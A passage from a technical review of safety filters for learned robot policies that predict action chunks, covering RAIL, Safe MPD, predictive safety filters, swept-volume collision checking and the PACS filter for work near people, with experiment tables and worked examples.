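3. RAIL checks the head plan, the first h actions of the new chunk. It computes an outer bound on the space that the robot would pass through and tests whether this space overlaps with an obstacle.
4. If the head plan passes, the backup planner searches for a collision-free stopping motion that starts where the head plan ends.
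5. If the planner finds one, the robot executes the head plan next and stores the new stopping motion. If step 3 or 4 fails, the robot switches to its stored backup for the next h actions, and the policy tries again in the following round. Once the backup runs out, the robot has stopped, and the planner prepares a new one as in step 1.

RAIL never checks actions h + 1 to H. Its backup planner can be simple because it only has to find a safe motion, not finish the task. For an arm, the planner searches over about one number per joint, and it can be set to keep the backup motion close to what the policy proposed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) uses the same combination of an intended motion and a verified stop.

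RAIL's guarantee depends on information that many robots lack. Jung and colleagues assume that the filter has access to the robot's true state and the positions of the relevant objects. The filter must also predict the robot's next observation. This is feasible when the observation consists of joint angles and object positions, but they call it a main limitation for policies that use camera images.

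### RAIL in two mazes

In their first experiments, Jung and colleagues simulated a robot as a single moving point that had to reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or exceeding a speed limit. The diffusion policy predicted 32 actions at a time, and the robot executed 16 of them. Jung and colleagues included trajectories that ran into obstacles in the training data so that the policy would conflict with the safety rules. The policy's results without a filter are therefore weak evidence of how often diffusion policies collide in general.

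The experiments compared RAIL with the unfiltered policy, the backup planner on its own, and a diffusion policy steered away from dangerous actions by a learned safety classifier. The table gives averages over three runs of 100 episodes, with results for the medium maze before the slash and for the large maze after it.

| Method | Task success (%) | Steps with a collision (%) | Safe success (%) | Episode length (steps) |
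|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100 / 100 | 5.17 / 5.66 | 15 / 15 | 278 / 470 |
| Policy with safety classifier | 100 / 100 | 4.64 / 4.85 | 18 / 18 | 285 / 448 |
| Backup planner | 58 / 49 | 0 / 0 | 58 / 49 | 692 / 921 |
| RAIL | 97 / 95 | 0 / 0 | 97 / 95 | 310 / 532 |

RAIL reports collisions as a percentage of transitions, the single steps from one state to the next, so its collision figures can't be compared with the per-episode rates that Agarwal or Cui and colleagues reported. The unfiltered policy collided in about 5% of its steps, but 85% of its episodes broke a safety rule at least once, and an average episode in the medium maze contained about 14 colliding steps.

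RAIL works because the diffusion policy supplies the route through the maze and the backup planner takes over near the walls. On its own, the planner never collided, but it plans only a short way ahead and reached the goal in about half of the episodes. The policy alone can find its way through the maze but runs into walls. Adding the learned classifier made little difference, since it only makes unsafe actions less likely. Jung and colleagues also found that RAIL intervened less often when the policy had trained for longer, although nothing in the training rewarded safety.

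### RAIL on a pick-and-place task

In the second simulated task, which is closer to ordinary robot work, an arm has to pick up a can from a cluttered table and place it in a bin. Jung and colleagues trained a diffusion policy and an ACT policy on 184 safe, successful demonstrations. The filter represents every object as a box and lets the gripper touch the can, since grasping requires contact. Each method ran for 50 episodes with each of five random seeds.

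| Method | Task success (%) | Steps with a collision (%) | Safe success (%) | Episode length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78 | 27.2 | 58 | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68 | 0 | 68 | 1,385 |
| ACT | 74 | 35.4 | 62 | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58 | 0 | 58 | 1,294 |

RAIL removed all collisions for both policies, but safe success rose only for the diffusion policy, from 58% to 68%. For ACT, it fell from 62% to 58%, a drop small enough to be chance. Even so, the ACT result illustrates that a filter can prevent every collision without increasing safe successes.

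Unlike a perfect filter, RAIL can reduce safe success by interfering with episodes that would have been safe without it. Its boxes and outer bounds take up more room than the real objects and arm, so it probably rejects some safe motions. After a backup manoeuvre, the policy also has to continue from a position it might not have reached by itself.

Episodes with the diffusion policy took nearly twice as long with RAIL, which Jung and colleagues take as a sign that the policy and the filter often conflict. In one episode, the arm had to reach through a narrow gap, and the policy repeatedly proposed unsafe plans before it produced one that passed. A diffusion policy can recover from a stop this way because its chunks vary, whereas a policy that always returned the same chunk could stay stuck. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli, 2026) uses this variety directly by sampling several chunks and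 executing the best-ranked one that passes a check. Jung and colleagues' project page shows more productive interventions, such as RAIL correcting the placing path so that the can doesn't hit a cereal box.

The number of actions executed per chunk, called the execution horizon, also affected the results. For each type of policy and each execution horizon, Jung and colleagues trained eight policies with different settings and measured how much RAIL changed their safe success. The table gives the change in percentage points.

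| Policy and execution horizon | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, 8 actions | +4 | +9.25 | +16 |
| Diffusion policy, 16 actions | −14 | +2.25 | +10 |
| ACT, 8 actions | −4 | +2 | +8 |
| ACT, 16 actions | −18 | −7.2 | +4 |

Jung and colleagues emphasise that every group contained at least one policy that RAIL improved. The means are better evidence, because the best of eight policies can look good by luck. For both types of policy, the mean results were better when 8 actions were executed.

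A likely reason is that RAIL accepts or rejects each head plan as a whole, so a shorter plan discards fewer good actions when a later one is unacceptable. In the wall example with h = 8, RAIL would find no room to stop after action 8, reject all eight actions and brake immediately. The robot would stop 37 centimetres from the wall. With h = 4, RAIL would accept the first four actions and reject the next four, and the robot would stop 17 centimetres from the wall.

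Computing time limits how short the head plan can be. In a test on a real Franka Panda arm, RAIL needed about 0.42 seconds per plan, and it has to finish each plan while the robot executes the previous one. Eight 50-millisecond actions last 0.40 seconds, so they would run out just before the next plan was ready. The arm had to move an object past wine glasses and stacked blocks, which the system located with printed markers and assumed to be stationary. RAIL completed the task safely while the unfiltered policy broke the safety rules, but Jung and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran. The test shows that the method can run in real time, but it is too small to estimate a failure rate.

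### When stopping holds up the task

Some of the lost time comes from using a backup that only stops the robot. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes this weakness in an earlier method, model predictive shielding. That method simulates the policy's next action and then the backup. If the simulated backup brings the robot safely to rest, the robot is in a *recoverable* state and may execute the action. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup, which might stop it in front of an obstacle it could easily have gone around.

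Banerjee and colleagues add a planner that searches for a detour whenever the policy's action is unacceptable. The robot must be able to recover from every state along the detour using the original stopping manoeuvre, so the safety proof still holds. If the planner finds no detour, the robot stops as before. On 13 simulated benchmarks, the trained policies triggered the shield 76% less often than with the earlier method and earned 29% higher rewards. Both gains come partly from what the policies learned from the detours during training, so they don't show how much the planner would help a policy that is already trained, like those in the RAIL experiments.

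### Checking for a stop after every action

RAIL checks for a backup only at the end of the head plan. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) presents Safe MPD, a method for planning vehicle routes that checks for a backup after each action. Like a diffusion policy, Safe MPD turns random noise into a motion over many rounds, but it uses a mathematical model of the vehicle and a cost function instead of a network trained on demonstrations.

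The safety check is a simulation called a *shielded rollout*. The program simulates the first proposed action and then the backup manoeuvre. If the vehicle avoids all violations and reaches a state where it can remain safe, the program accepts the action and moves on to the next one. At the first action that fails, the program switches to the backup for the rest of the plan. In the wall example, it would accept actions 1 to 7, reject action 8 and brake, leaving the robot 2 centimetres from the wall. The program finds the longest acceptable prefix without anyone choosing h in advance.

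Safe MPD applies this procedure to all 20,000 candidate motions in each of 100 refinement rounds. After each round it takes a weighted average of the candidates. An average of safe motions can be unsafe, as with the overlapping chunks in temporal ensembling, so the program also runs a shielded rollout on the finished plan. Kim, Majd and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle following the result stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a safe state and its motion between time steps is also safe.

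They tested the method in simulated parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 trials for each of three vehicles. The tractor-trailers also had to avoid jackknifing, where the trailer folds towards the tractor. For comparison, one planner received a high penalty for unsafe states, and another used guidance, which nudges the planned path away from violations.

| Vehicle | Safe MPD: success / violations | Penalty: success / violations | Guidance: success / violations |
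|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 89% / 4% |
| Tractor-trailer, speed set directly | 100% / 0% | 64% / 36% | 51% / 43% |
| Tractor-trailer, acceleration controlled | 98% / 0% | 81% / 19% | 80% / 20% |

These violation rates are fractions of trials, unlike RAIL's collision figures. Zero violations in 100 trials is by itself compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The proof supports a stronger claim, but only for the simulated vehicles. Tests on physical vehicles are still to come.

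For the simple car and the first tractor-trailer, the backup is to set the speed to zero, which takes effect at once in the model. These vehicles have no stopping distance, so the experiments with them don't test the braking problem. The acceleration-controlled tractor-trailer needs time to stop, so the program has to simulate a longer backup after every action, and planning took 1.63 seconds on average instead of 0.58.

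### Predictive safety filters

The idea of keeping a verified escape plan is older than chunk-predicting policies. In 2018, Wabersich and Zeilinger, in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a *predictive safety filter* that can sit between any learned controller and a machine. At each time step, the controller proposes a single input. The filter then searches for a plan of N inputs, u₀ to u₍N−1₎, that solves

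$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_0 \rVert$$

while every planned state and input stays within its limits and the final state lies in a *terminal safe set*, a region where a known controller can keep the machine safe from then on. If the filter can use the proposed input as u₀, it passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest input from which it can still find a safe plan.

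If the filter finds no new plan, it falls back on the previous one. The first input of that plan has already been executed, and the remaining N − 1 inputs still lead to the terminal safe set. If the filter keeps failing, the machine follows the old plan until it reaches that set. In terms of action chunks, the filter verifies one action from the learned controller and supplies the rest itself. Those remaining actions are also verified, but the filter chooses them to reach the safe set, regardless of what the learned controller would have done next.

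Wabersich and Zeilinger designed the filter for machines whose behaviour is only partly known. It predicts that behaviour with a model learned from data and compensates for prediction errors by making the limits stricter for later steps of the plan. In their test, a simulated pendulum had to swing up without overshooting, and the filter planned 20 steps ahead. With their settings, the limits tighten by 2% after one step and by about 38% after 20. The tightening leaves room for errors to grow, but it also rules out plans that would have been safe.

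With the filter, the learning controller swung the pendulum up after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking the limits it broke when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any amount of tightening, the filter keeps the machine safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and the filter can find a plan at the start. They give no simple formula for how small the error must be, but suggest finding it by simulation, and they chose the settings for the pendulum in the same way. The experiment therefore relies on sampling for a quantity that the theorem only shows to exist.

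In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warned that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make such filters fail. For example, if someone pushes the robot closer to the wall than its stopping distance, no safe plan exists, and the induction argument doesn't cover what to do next. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it penalizes exceeding the limits instead of forbidding it. Under their assumptions, its plans return the robot to states where the original filter works, though they can't undo a collision that has already happened.

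## How is the motion between predicted actions checked?

A chunk lists one target per control step, but the arm also passes through the positions between them. A backup rule like RAIL's therefore needs to check the whole path of both the prefix and the stopping motion.

### Testing positions along the path

Suppose a gripper finger 2 cm thick moves sideways at 1 m/s. With control steps of 50 milliseconds, its targets are 5 cm apart, which leaves 3 cm of untested space between the finger's positions at consecutive targets. If an upright rod 2 cm thick stands in that space, the finger is clear of it at both targets but hits it in between. Son, Jung and Kim (2025), in *NeuralSVCD for Efficient Swept Volume Collision Detection*, call this a tunneling error.

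A checker can account for the motion between tested positions by testing more positions and treating the robot as slightly larger than it is. If no point on the robot travels more than 5 mm between tests, every point stays within 2.5 mm of its position at the previous test or the next one, so the checker can't miss a stationary obstacle if it enlarges the robot by 2.5 mm on all sides.

In general, the margin has to be half the largest movement between two tests. Testing only the targets would also work in this example, but would require a margin of 2.5 cm. A gripper 6 cm wide would then need an opening of 11 cm, compared with 6.5 cm for ten tests per action.

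For an arm, the 5 mm limit applies to whichever point moves fastest, which isn't always the gripper. A point 80 cm from the shoulder joint moves 5 mm when the joint turns only 0.36 degrees. If several joints turn at once, the movements they cause can add up.

The spacing can also vary along the path. If the nearest obstacle is 20 cm away, the arm can't touch it until some point on the arm has moved 20 cm, which takes at least four actions at 1 m/s. A checker that measures this distance can skip tests where the arm is far from obstacles and concentrate them where it is close.

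Some recent systems for learned policies still test only the targets. NUDGE, presented in *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (Guo and Kavraki, 2026), pushes a chunk away from obstacles while the policy is still generating it. It covers the robot with spheres and measures their distance to the nearest obstacle at each pose in the chunk. Guo and Kavraki state that it doesn't check the motion between poses. Its safety margin makes up for this only if it is at least half the largest movement between consecutive poses.

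### How much sampled checks can miss

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, 2026) tested paths from RRT-Connect, a standard planner that joins waypoints with straight segments and tests sample positions along them. All the paths had passed the planner's own check, but when Chen and colleagues checked the continuous motion, between 53% and 93% of the paths collided, depending on the scene. The scenes were shelves, tables and a cage, many with narrow passages. The continuous check also used the complete shapes of the obstacles, so gaps between samples may not explain every failure. The targets in an action chunk are usually closer together than a planner's waypoints, so these rates don't apply to action chunks.

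Son and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training a neural network to detect collisions and using it in two versions of a motion planner. One version searches the continuous motion for its worst moment, while the other tests only fixed waypoints. Each version attempted 500 problems per task, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot reached the goal without any collision.

| Task | Success, continuous check | Success, waypoints only |
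|---|---|---|
| Putting dishes into a rack | 99.3% | 8.5% |
| Inserting a peg with two arms | 92.8% | 82.2% |
| Carrying a pickaxe through a mine | 92.2% | 1.0% |

The two versions were much closer on motions that no planner had optimised, with peak accuracies about two percentage points apart. The waypoint spacing may have differed between the two experiments, but the planner probably also contributed to the collapse. It searches for paths that score well on the check, and a path that passes through an obstacle between two waypoints scores very well. A system that adjusts or selects chunks until they pass a sampled check could fail in the same way, even if the check rarely errs on ordinary motions.

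### Checking the swept volume

The alternative is to compute the swept volume, all the space the robot's body passes through during the motion, and test whether any obstacle overlaps it. This avoids the gaps that sampling leaves. The exact swept volume of an arm takes a lot of computation, as the survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) notes, because each link turns about its own joint while all the joints before it also move. Practical methods use a simpler shape instead.

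One such shape is the convex hull of a link's positions at the start and end of a short segment, which is what a rubber sheet stretched around both would enclose. Son and colleagues point out that hulls are exact only if the link moves without rotating. When it rotates, its points travel on arcs that bulge out of the hull. For a point 80 cm from the joint, the bulge is 0.25 mm for a turn of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) but 2.5 cm for a turn of 0.5 radians. A check that uses a hull over a long segment can therefore miss a real collision.

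A proof needs a shape that certainly contains the true swept volume. If this larger shape touches no obstacle, neither does the robot.

### How RAIL bounds the swept volume

Jung and colleagues construct such a shape from the policy's head plan, the actions intended for execution:

1. Divide the duration of the head plan into short intervals of length δ.
2. For each interval, bound the angle of every joint. If joint j starts the interval at angle θⱼ with speed ωⱼ, and its acceleration never exceeds aⱼ, then throughout the interval its angle stays within

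$$\theta_j \pm \left(\delta\,|\omega_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}a_j\delta^2\right).$$

3. Enclose the resulting rotations. As a joint turns, the point (cos θ, sin θ) moves along an arc of the unit circle. Draw a rectangle around that arc and insert every point of the rectangle into Rodrigues' formula, which turns a cosine and a sine into a rotation about the joint's axis w:

$$R = I + \sin\theta\,[w]_\times + (1-\cos\theta)\,[w]_\times^2.$$

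Here I is the identity matrix and [w]× is the matrix that computes the cross product with w. The resulting set contains every rotation the joint makes during the interval. The method multiplies these sets along the arm, from the base to each link, to get a set containing every orientation and position the link can have during the interval. It then attaches the link's shape to obtain the space the link may occupy. Finally, it takes the union of these spaces over all links and intervals and tests it against the obstacles.

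Two of the printed formulas need small corrections for this argument to work, and the steps above use the corrected versions. The printed angle bound uses the speed instead of its absolute value, so it fails for joints turning in the negative direction. The printed rectangle leaves out the top of the arc.

Suppose a joint turns at 1 radian per second and can accelerate at up to 5 rad/s². For a 50-millisecond interval, the bound on its motion is 0.056 radians in either direction, or 4.5 cm at a distance of 80 cm from the joint. A 10-millisecond interval reduces this distance to about 8 mm. Shorter intervals give a tighter shape but require more tests. For an arm with seven links, dividing eight actions into 10-millisecond intervals produces 280 sets to test against the obstacles.

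RAIL stores these sets as *polynomial zonotopes*. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding several arrows, each scaled by any factor from −1 to 1. Two arrows at right angles give a rectangle, and more arrows give a many-sided shape that is always convex and symmetric. In a polynomial zonotope, as *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (2023) defines it, the factors can also be multiplied together or raised to powers, so the shape can curve. A computer can add and multiply these sets much like numbers, and when it has to simplify a result, it uses a simpler set that contains the original.

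The check is cautious because it covers positions the robot may never reach. Its angle bound allows a joint to turn either way, although the joint's starting speed usually settles the direction. It also treats the joints as independent within an interval. If the shoulder turns left while the elbow turns right to keep the hand still, the check also covers positions where only the shoulder has turned. A pass therefore proves that the motion is free of collisions under the assumptions, but a robot whose motion fails the check may not hit anything.

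Rejecting too many plans can keep the robot from finishing its task. When Guo and Kavraki ran RAIL on simulated pick-and-place tasks with added obstacles, the robot touched no obstacle in 200 episodes but completed the task in only one. The backup controlled the robot for roughly 80% of the steps. They point out that the backup's goal doesn't describe the full task, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from cautious geometric checks.

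### When the arm does not move as predicted

Step 2 needs a maximum acceleration for each joint. Jung and colleagues use the highest acceleration in the demonstrations plus a small amount, but this isn't a physical limit. A policy in an unfamiliar situation, or a jump between two chunks, may cause higher acceleration. If the joint in the example reached 15 rad/s² instead of 5, the bound for a 50-millisecond interval would be 1 cm too small at a distance of 80 cm. A limit based on what the motors can do would be safer, but it would make the sets larger and lead to more rejected plans.

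With 10-millisecond intervals, the same mistake would cause an error of only 0.4 mm. But the checker would need the position and speed at the start of each interval, and a chunk specifies only one target every 50 milliseconds. The motion between targets depends on the controller that follows them.

Some learned policies give a velocity for every position instead of a list of targets. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) follows the planned motion of such a policy to its goal and uses the smallest clearance along it as the safety measure. This works because the policy determines its entire future motion, whereas a chunk determines the motion only up to its last action.

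No controller follows its targets exactly. In *Real-time Funnel Generation for Restricted Motion Planning*, Ravanbakhsh, Laine and Seshia (2019) argue that a planner must allow for this tracking error, and they keep the allowance small by restricting the motions the planner may choose. A designer can't easily restrict a learned policy in the same way. ARMOUR, the method that RAIL builds on, combines the planner with a tracking controller that accounts for uncertain masses (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023, *Can't Touch This*). But Jung and colleagues used a joint impedance controller in their hardware test, which behaves like a spring between the arm and its target. They predicted the arm's future position from the policy's target angles and a measured delay, and their published bound has no separate term for tracking error.

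Such a term can easily exceed the margin for sampling. If the shoulder and elbow are each off by 0.01 radians, and the fingertip is 80 cm from the shoulder and 40 cm from the elbow, the fingertip can be 12 mm from its predicted position. A sampled check with a margin of 2.5 mm would then need a margin of 14.5 mm.

The error can be much larger if the motors lack the strength for the motion. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) describes planners that ignore the robot's mass and output paths it can't execute, especially with a heavy load. Slowing or smoothing such a path afterwards can invalidate its collision check. In the paper's tests with a 3 kg load, a planner that stays within torque limits succeeded in 99.7% of cases, compared with 72–77% for the planners that don't. Any smoothing or rescaling of a chunk has to happen before the safety check, so that the check covers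 the commands the motors receive.

### When an obstacle is not where the map puts it

RAIL relies on its boxes being in the right place. If a measured position can be 1 cm off, the box has to grow by 1 cm on every side.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of position errors on a simulated arm that had to move between 150 small spheres. RRT-Connect's paths collided 40% of the time with exact positions and 68% of the time with random errors that had a standard deviation of 2 cm in each direction. Their own planner widens its margin where either the measured positions or its learned model of the swept volume is uncertain. With a margin of one standard deviation, 9% of its paths collided under the 2 cm errors. A margin of two standard deviations eliminated the collisions but reduced the success rate from 81% to 69%, because the planner had less room to find a path. They assume that the errors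 follow a bell curve, which may not be true for a real camera.

Maps built directly from a depth camera have further sources of error. NUDGE's map consists of cubes 2 cm wide, so the rod from the first example would be about one cube thick. In its real-robot test, the map came from a single camera, which can't see behind objects. The software that computes the distances, cuRoboV2, missed about 1% of collisions at best in Sundaralingam and colleagues' own evaluation, which is a low rate for a map computed from images.

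### Allowing the contact that a task needs

In the can task, RAIL exempts only contact between the gripper and the can. Jung and colleagues also change the rules by phase, so the can itself must not hit anything while the robot is placing it.

Guo and Kavraki use a much broader exemption in their simulated tests. They remove the target object, the basket and the table from the obstacle map, so the check wouldn't detect even the forearm hitting the table. Exempting only the pair that has to touch, such as the fingertips and the can, leaves fewer collisions undetected.

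An exemption also has to end at the right time, because a held object counts as part of the robot. NUDGE represents whatever the gripper holds as a 7 cm sphere, which may not cover a long box. If the system misjudges the task phase, it may exempt a contact that is no longer needed or leave the held object out of the check.

Even a correct exemption doesn't limit how hard the robot presses. In *Serving Time* (2023), the robot carries objects on a tray without gripping them, and the planner computes outer bounds on the forces and torques between object and tray as well as on the arm's motion. Computing these bounds requires a model of the contact, which a policy that handles many different household objects usually lacks.

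### What a geometric check costs

RAIL takes 0.42 seconds per plan, which allows fewer than two and a half checks per second. Jung and colleagues didn't aim for the fastest implementation, so faster checks of this kind may be possible. But collision tests generally take a lot of computation. According to *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*, they take up 90% of the computing time in sampling-based planners.

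Newer methods are much faster, mainly because they run many simple calculations in parallel on a graphics processor or replace the geometric calculations with a neural network. The times in the table can't be used to rank the methods because they cover different amounts of work on different hardware.

| Method | Motion between poses | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL (Jung and colleagues) | Outer bound | 420 ms | One plan |
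| Learned swept volume (Chen and colleagues) | Estimate by a network | 78 ms | One complete planning step on a real arm |
| NUDGE (Guo and Kavraki) | Not checked | 2.5 ms | Extra time per chunk of 50 actions |
| NeuralSVCD (Son and colleagues) | Estimate by a network | 0.064 ms | One collision query at 90% accuracy |

NUDGE also needs an up-to-date map, and updating it took another 3.3 milliseconds in a separate test. At these speeds, a system could update its map and steer every chunk around obstacles without noticeably delaying the policy. However, NUDGE does not guarantee that the robot will avoid obstacles. In simulation with one obstacle, the robot still touched it in 2.3% of control steps.

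NeuralSVCD checks continuous motion and is faster than the classical methods at equal accuracy. To reach 90% accuracy, using convex hulls took about 120 times as long as NeuralSVCD. Testing separate poses with the same geometry took about 590 times as long, because detecting brief grazing contacts requires very closely spaced tests. A continuous check can therefore be faster than a sampled one. But NeuralSVCD's accuracy peaked at about 95%, on a test set full of near misses, and it needs complete 3D models of the robot and its surroundings.

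A network that underestimates the swept volume can approve a motion that collides, and Chen and colleagues show a case of this. In *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, Kwon, Michaux and colleagues (2024) add a statistical guarantee to a network of this kind, which predicts spheres that should enclose the moving arm. On a separate set of motions, they measure how much each predicted sphere would have to grow to contain the correctly computed one, and they enlarge all future predictions accordingly.

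If each enlarged sphere is large enough with probability 1 − ε, the theorem gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹ that an approved motion of an arm with n joints is collision-free during one time interval. For seven joints and ε = 1%, that is about 92%. A prefix spans many intervals, so a useful guarantee for all of it would need a much smaller ε and larger spheres. The theorem also assumes that the distances to the obstacles are exact and that the motions are similar to those in the comparison set. A policy in an unfamiliar situation may not produce such motions.

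A designer can use a fast network without relying on it for safety by letting it reject chunks but not approve them. The network discards most bad candidates within milliseconds, and a slower check with a proven outer bound examines the one the robot is about to execute. The network may wrongly reject a good chunk, but it can't make the final check accept a bad one. The time saved is limited because the slower check still has to run at least once for every prefix the robot executes.

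## How can a check hold when people move nearby?

RAIL's checks assume obstacles stay still. When people are nearby, a check has to treat every place they could reach before the robot stops as occupied, as the rule by Mitsch and colleagues does. For an arm that shares a table with someone, those places soon fill most of the workspace, so the system has to repeat the check many times per chunk.

### How far a person could get

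A person's reachable set contains every position their body could occupy within a given time. Suppose a sensor measures the position of a hand with an error of at most e, the measurement is τ seconds old, and the hand never moves faster than V. After another t seconds, the hand is within a distance of

$$r(t) = e + V(\tau + t)$$

from the measured position. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, set V to 1.6 m/s. With an error of 1 cm and a sensor delay of 20 milliseconds, the distance grows as follows:

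| Time after the check | Distance the hand may be from its measured position |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one action) | 12 cm |
| 0.4 s (8 actions) | 68 cm |
| 0.8 s (16 actions) | 132 cm |

The volume grows with the cube of this distance, so after eight actions it is about 175 times as large as after one. Pereira and Althoff, in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, attribute this fast growth to the robot not knowing how the person will choose to move. A limit on acceleration makes the volume smaller at first, because a hand at rest needs time to reach full speed.

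The calculation is quick. The software encloses each body part and each robot link in a capsule, which is a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their centre lines is no more than the sum of their radii. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues report in *SaRA* that their tool predicts a person's reachable set in a few microseconds.

The guarantee depends on an assumed limit on how fast people move. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) takes 2 m/s from the same standard that the later paper cites for 1.6 m/s. Neither speed is a physical limit. A person's arm in free fall exceeds 1.6 m/s after about 0.16 seconds, and a check based on 1.6 m/s then no longer covers where the arm goes.

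### Why a check made once per chunk expires

Suppose a system checks eight actions followed by a 0.2-second stop, which together take 0.6 seconds. A check that assumes the person stays at the measured position is out of date as soon as they move. A check that uses the reachable set, meaning everywhere the person could be within that time, holds for the full 0.6 seconds, but it passes only if the person's hand is at least a metre from everywhere the arm will go. The robot would therefore stand still while someone worked at the same table. For this reason, *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for robots that work with people, runs its safety checks continuously during each action instead of once beforehand.

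If the system repeats the check every millisecond, each check has to cover only one millisecond of intended motion plus the time needed to stop. With the same numbers, the hand may come within 36 cm of the arm's path. Nearly all of that distance comes from the braking time and the sensor delay, so harder braking or a faster sensor would let the robot work closer to people.

The safety check can run more often than the policy. In Thumm and Althoff's example, the policy chooses a new goal 5 times per second and the check runs 250 times per second. Each check prepares a new stop from the robot's latest state.

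Thumm and colleagues measured how much working time repeated checks save. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a switched-off arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path if it had reacted to them. With a system that stops the arm whenever anyone comes within 1.17 metres of its base, the arm covered 6.8% of the path it would have covered unfiltered. A repeated reachability check that stops the arm at the last safe moment raised this to 59.2%. Both systems forbid contact with a moving robot, and both have proofs that rest on the same assumptions.

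### Two rules for contact

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* introduces PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), a filter for policies that predict chunks. PACS can enforce either of two rules from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people:

- **Speed and separation monitoring** requires the robot to be at rest before a person could touch it, which is a form of passive safety.
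- **Power and force limiting** allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below a limit for the body part it might hit.

One condition covers both rules. At every moment of the motion, either the reachable sets of the robot and the person don't overlap, or

$$T_{\text{robot}} \le T_{\text{safe}},$$

where T is kinetic energy. Under speed and separation monitoring, T_safe is zero.

Energy limits depend on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the person can move away. In the limits that Thumm and colleagues use, a sharp edge may hit a hand with up to 0.375 joules if the hand is free, but only 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped against a surface. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of 43 and 10 centimetres per second.

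Treating every contact as a possible trap would slow the robot unnecessarily. SARA shield uses the reachable sets to rule out trapping where it can. For example, a table can't trap a hand that has no time to reach it, and neither can a gap that stays wider than the hand. In the simulation with recorded human motion, the arm covered 92.6% of its path when trapping was ruled out this way and 82.3% when every contact was treated as a possible trap.

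Thumm and colleagues also had a real arm press against a force sensor, with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. These tests concern the first impact. To limit the squeezing that follows, the arm needs a separate reaction, such as stopping when a force sensor detects contact. The energy rule counts only the robot's energy, so it assumes that people don't actively move into a harmful contact.

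ISO (2025) published the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications, in February. According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft from 2024 contains both rules and a simpler option, under which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. They argue that this option doesn't guarantee safety for heavy robots or sharp tools. At that speed, the 4 kg mass in the example carries 0.125 joules, about six times the limit for an edge against a trapped hand. The standard excludes medical uses and healthcare, so it probably wouldn't cover a robot that feeds patients.

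An engineer can also apply the energy limits to recorded motions. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) does this for a factory robot with learned control and finds a peak of 0.295 joules, below the 0.49 joules allowed for a blunt impact on a hand. The analysis covers hands, arms and the torso. The peak is above the 0.11 joules allowed for the face, so the result depends on people keeping their heads out of the robot's reach. The result also applies only to motions like the recorded ones, whereas a filter checks each new motion as it happens.

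### How PACS checks a chunk

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues describe PACS in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. It works as follows:

1. The policy receives camera images and joint angles and predicts a chunk of H actions. Each action is a change in the joint angles.
2. PACS adds these changes one after another to the current joint angles. This gives a list of waypoints, the joint positions the arm should pass through.
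3. A trajectory planner computes the fastest smooth motion through the waypoints that respects limits on joint speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). This step assigns a time to every position on the path.
4. PACS takes a short piece of this trajectory, starting from the robot's current state, and joins a braking manoeuvre to its end.
5. It computes the reachable sets of the robot and the person from the latest measurements and tests the combined motion, including the stop, against the chosen contact rule.
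6. If the motion passes, the robot executes the short piece. Otherwise it follows the last stop that passed.
7. PACS repeats steps 4 to 6 up to 1,000 times per second until the policy delivers a new chunk. If a later check passes while the robot is braking, the robot speeds up again.

In tests on a real arm, the robot executed six actions per chunk, each lasting 33 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 200 checks. As with RAIL, the guarantee follows by induction because the robot always has a verified stop.

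PACS brakes along the intended path. If q(s) is the arm's position at point s of the trajectory, the filter leaves q unchanged and only slows the rate ṡ at which s increases, from 1 at normal speed to 0 at rest. The joint speeds are

$$\dot q = \frac{dq}{ds}\,\dot s,$$

so halving ṡ halves every joint speed and cuts the kinetic energy to a quarter. The arm therefore stays on the path the policy chose, and when it starts moving again, the policy sees a position it might have reached anyway. A filter that pushes the arm aside can leave it in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the policy is more likely to fail.

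### Which part of the chunk PACS uses

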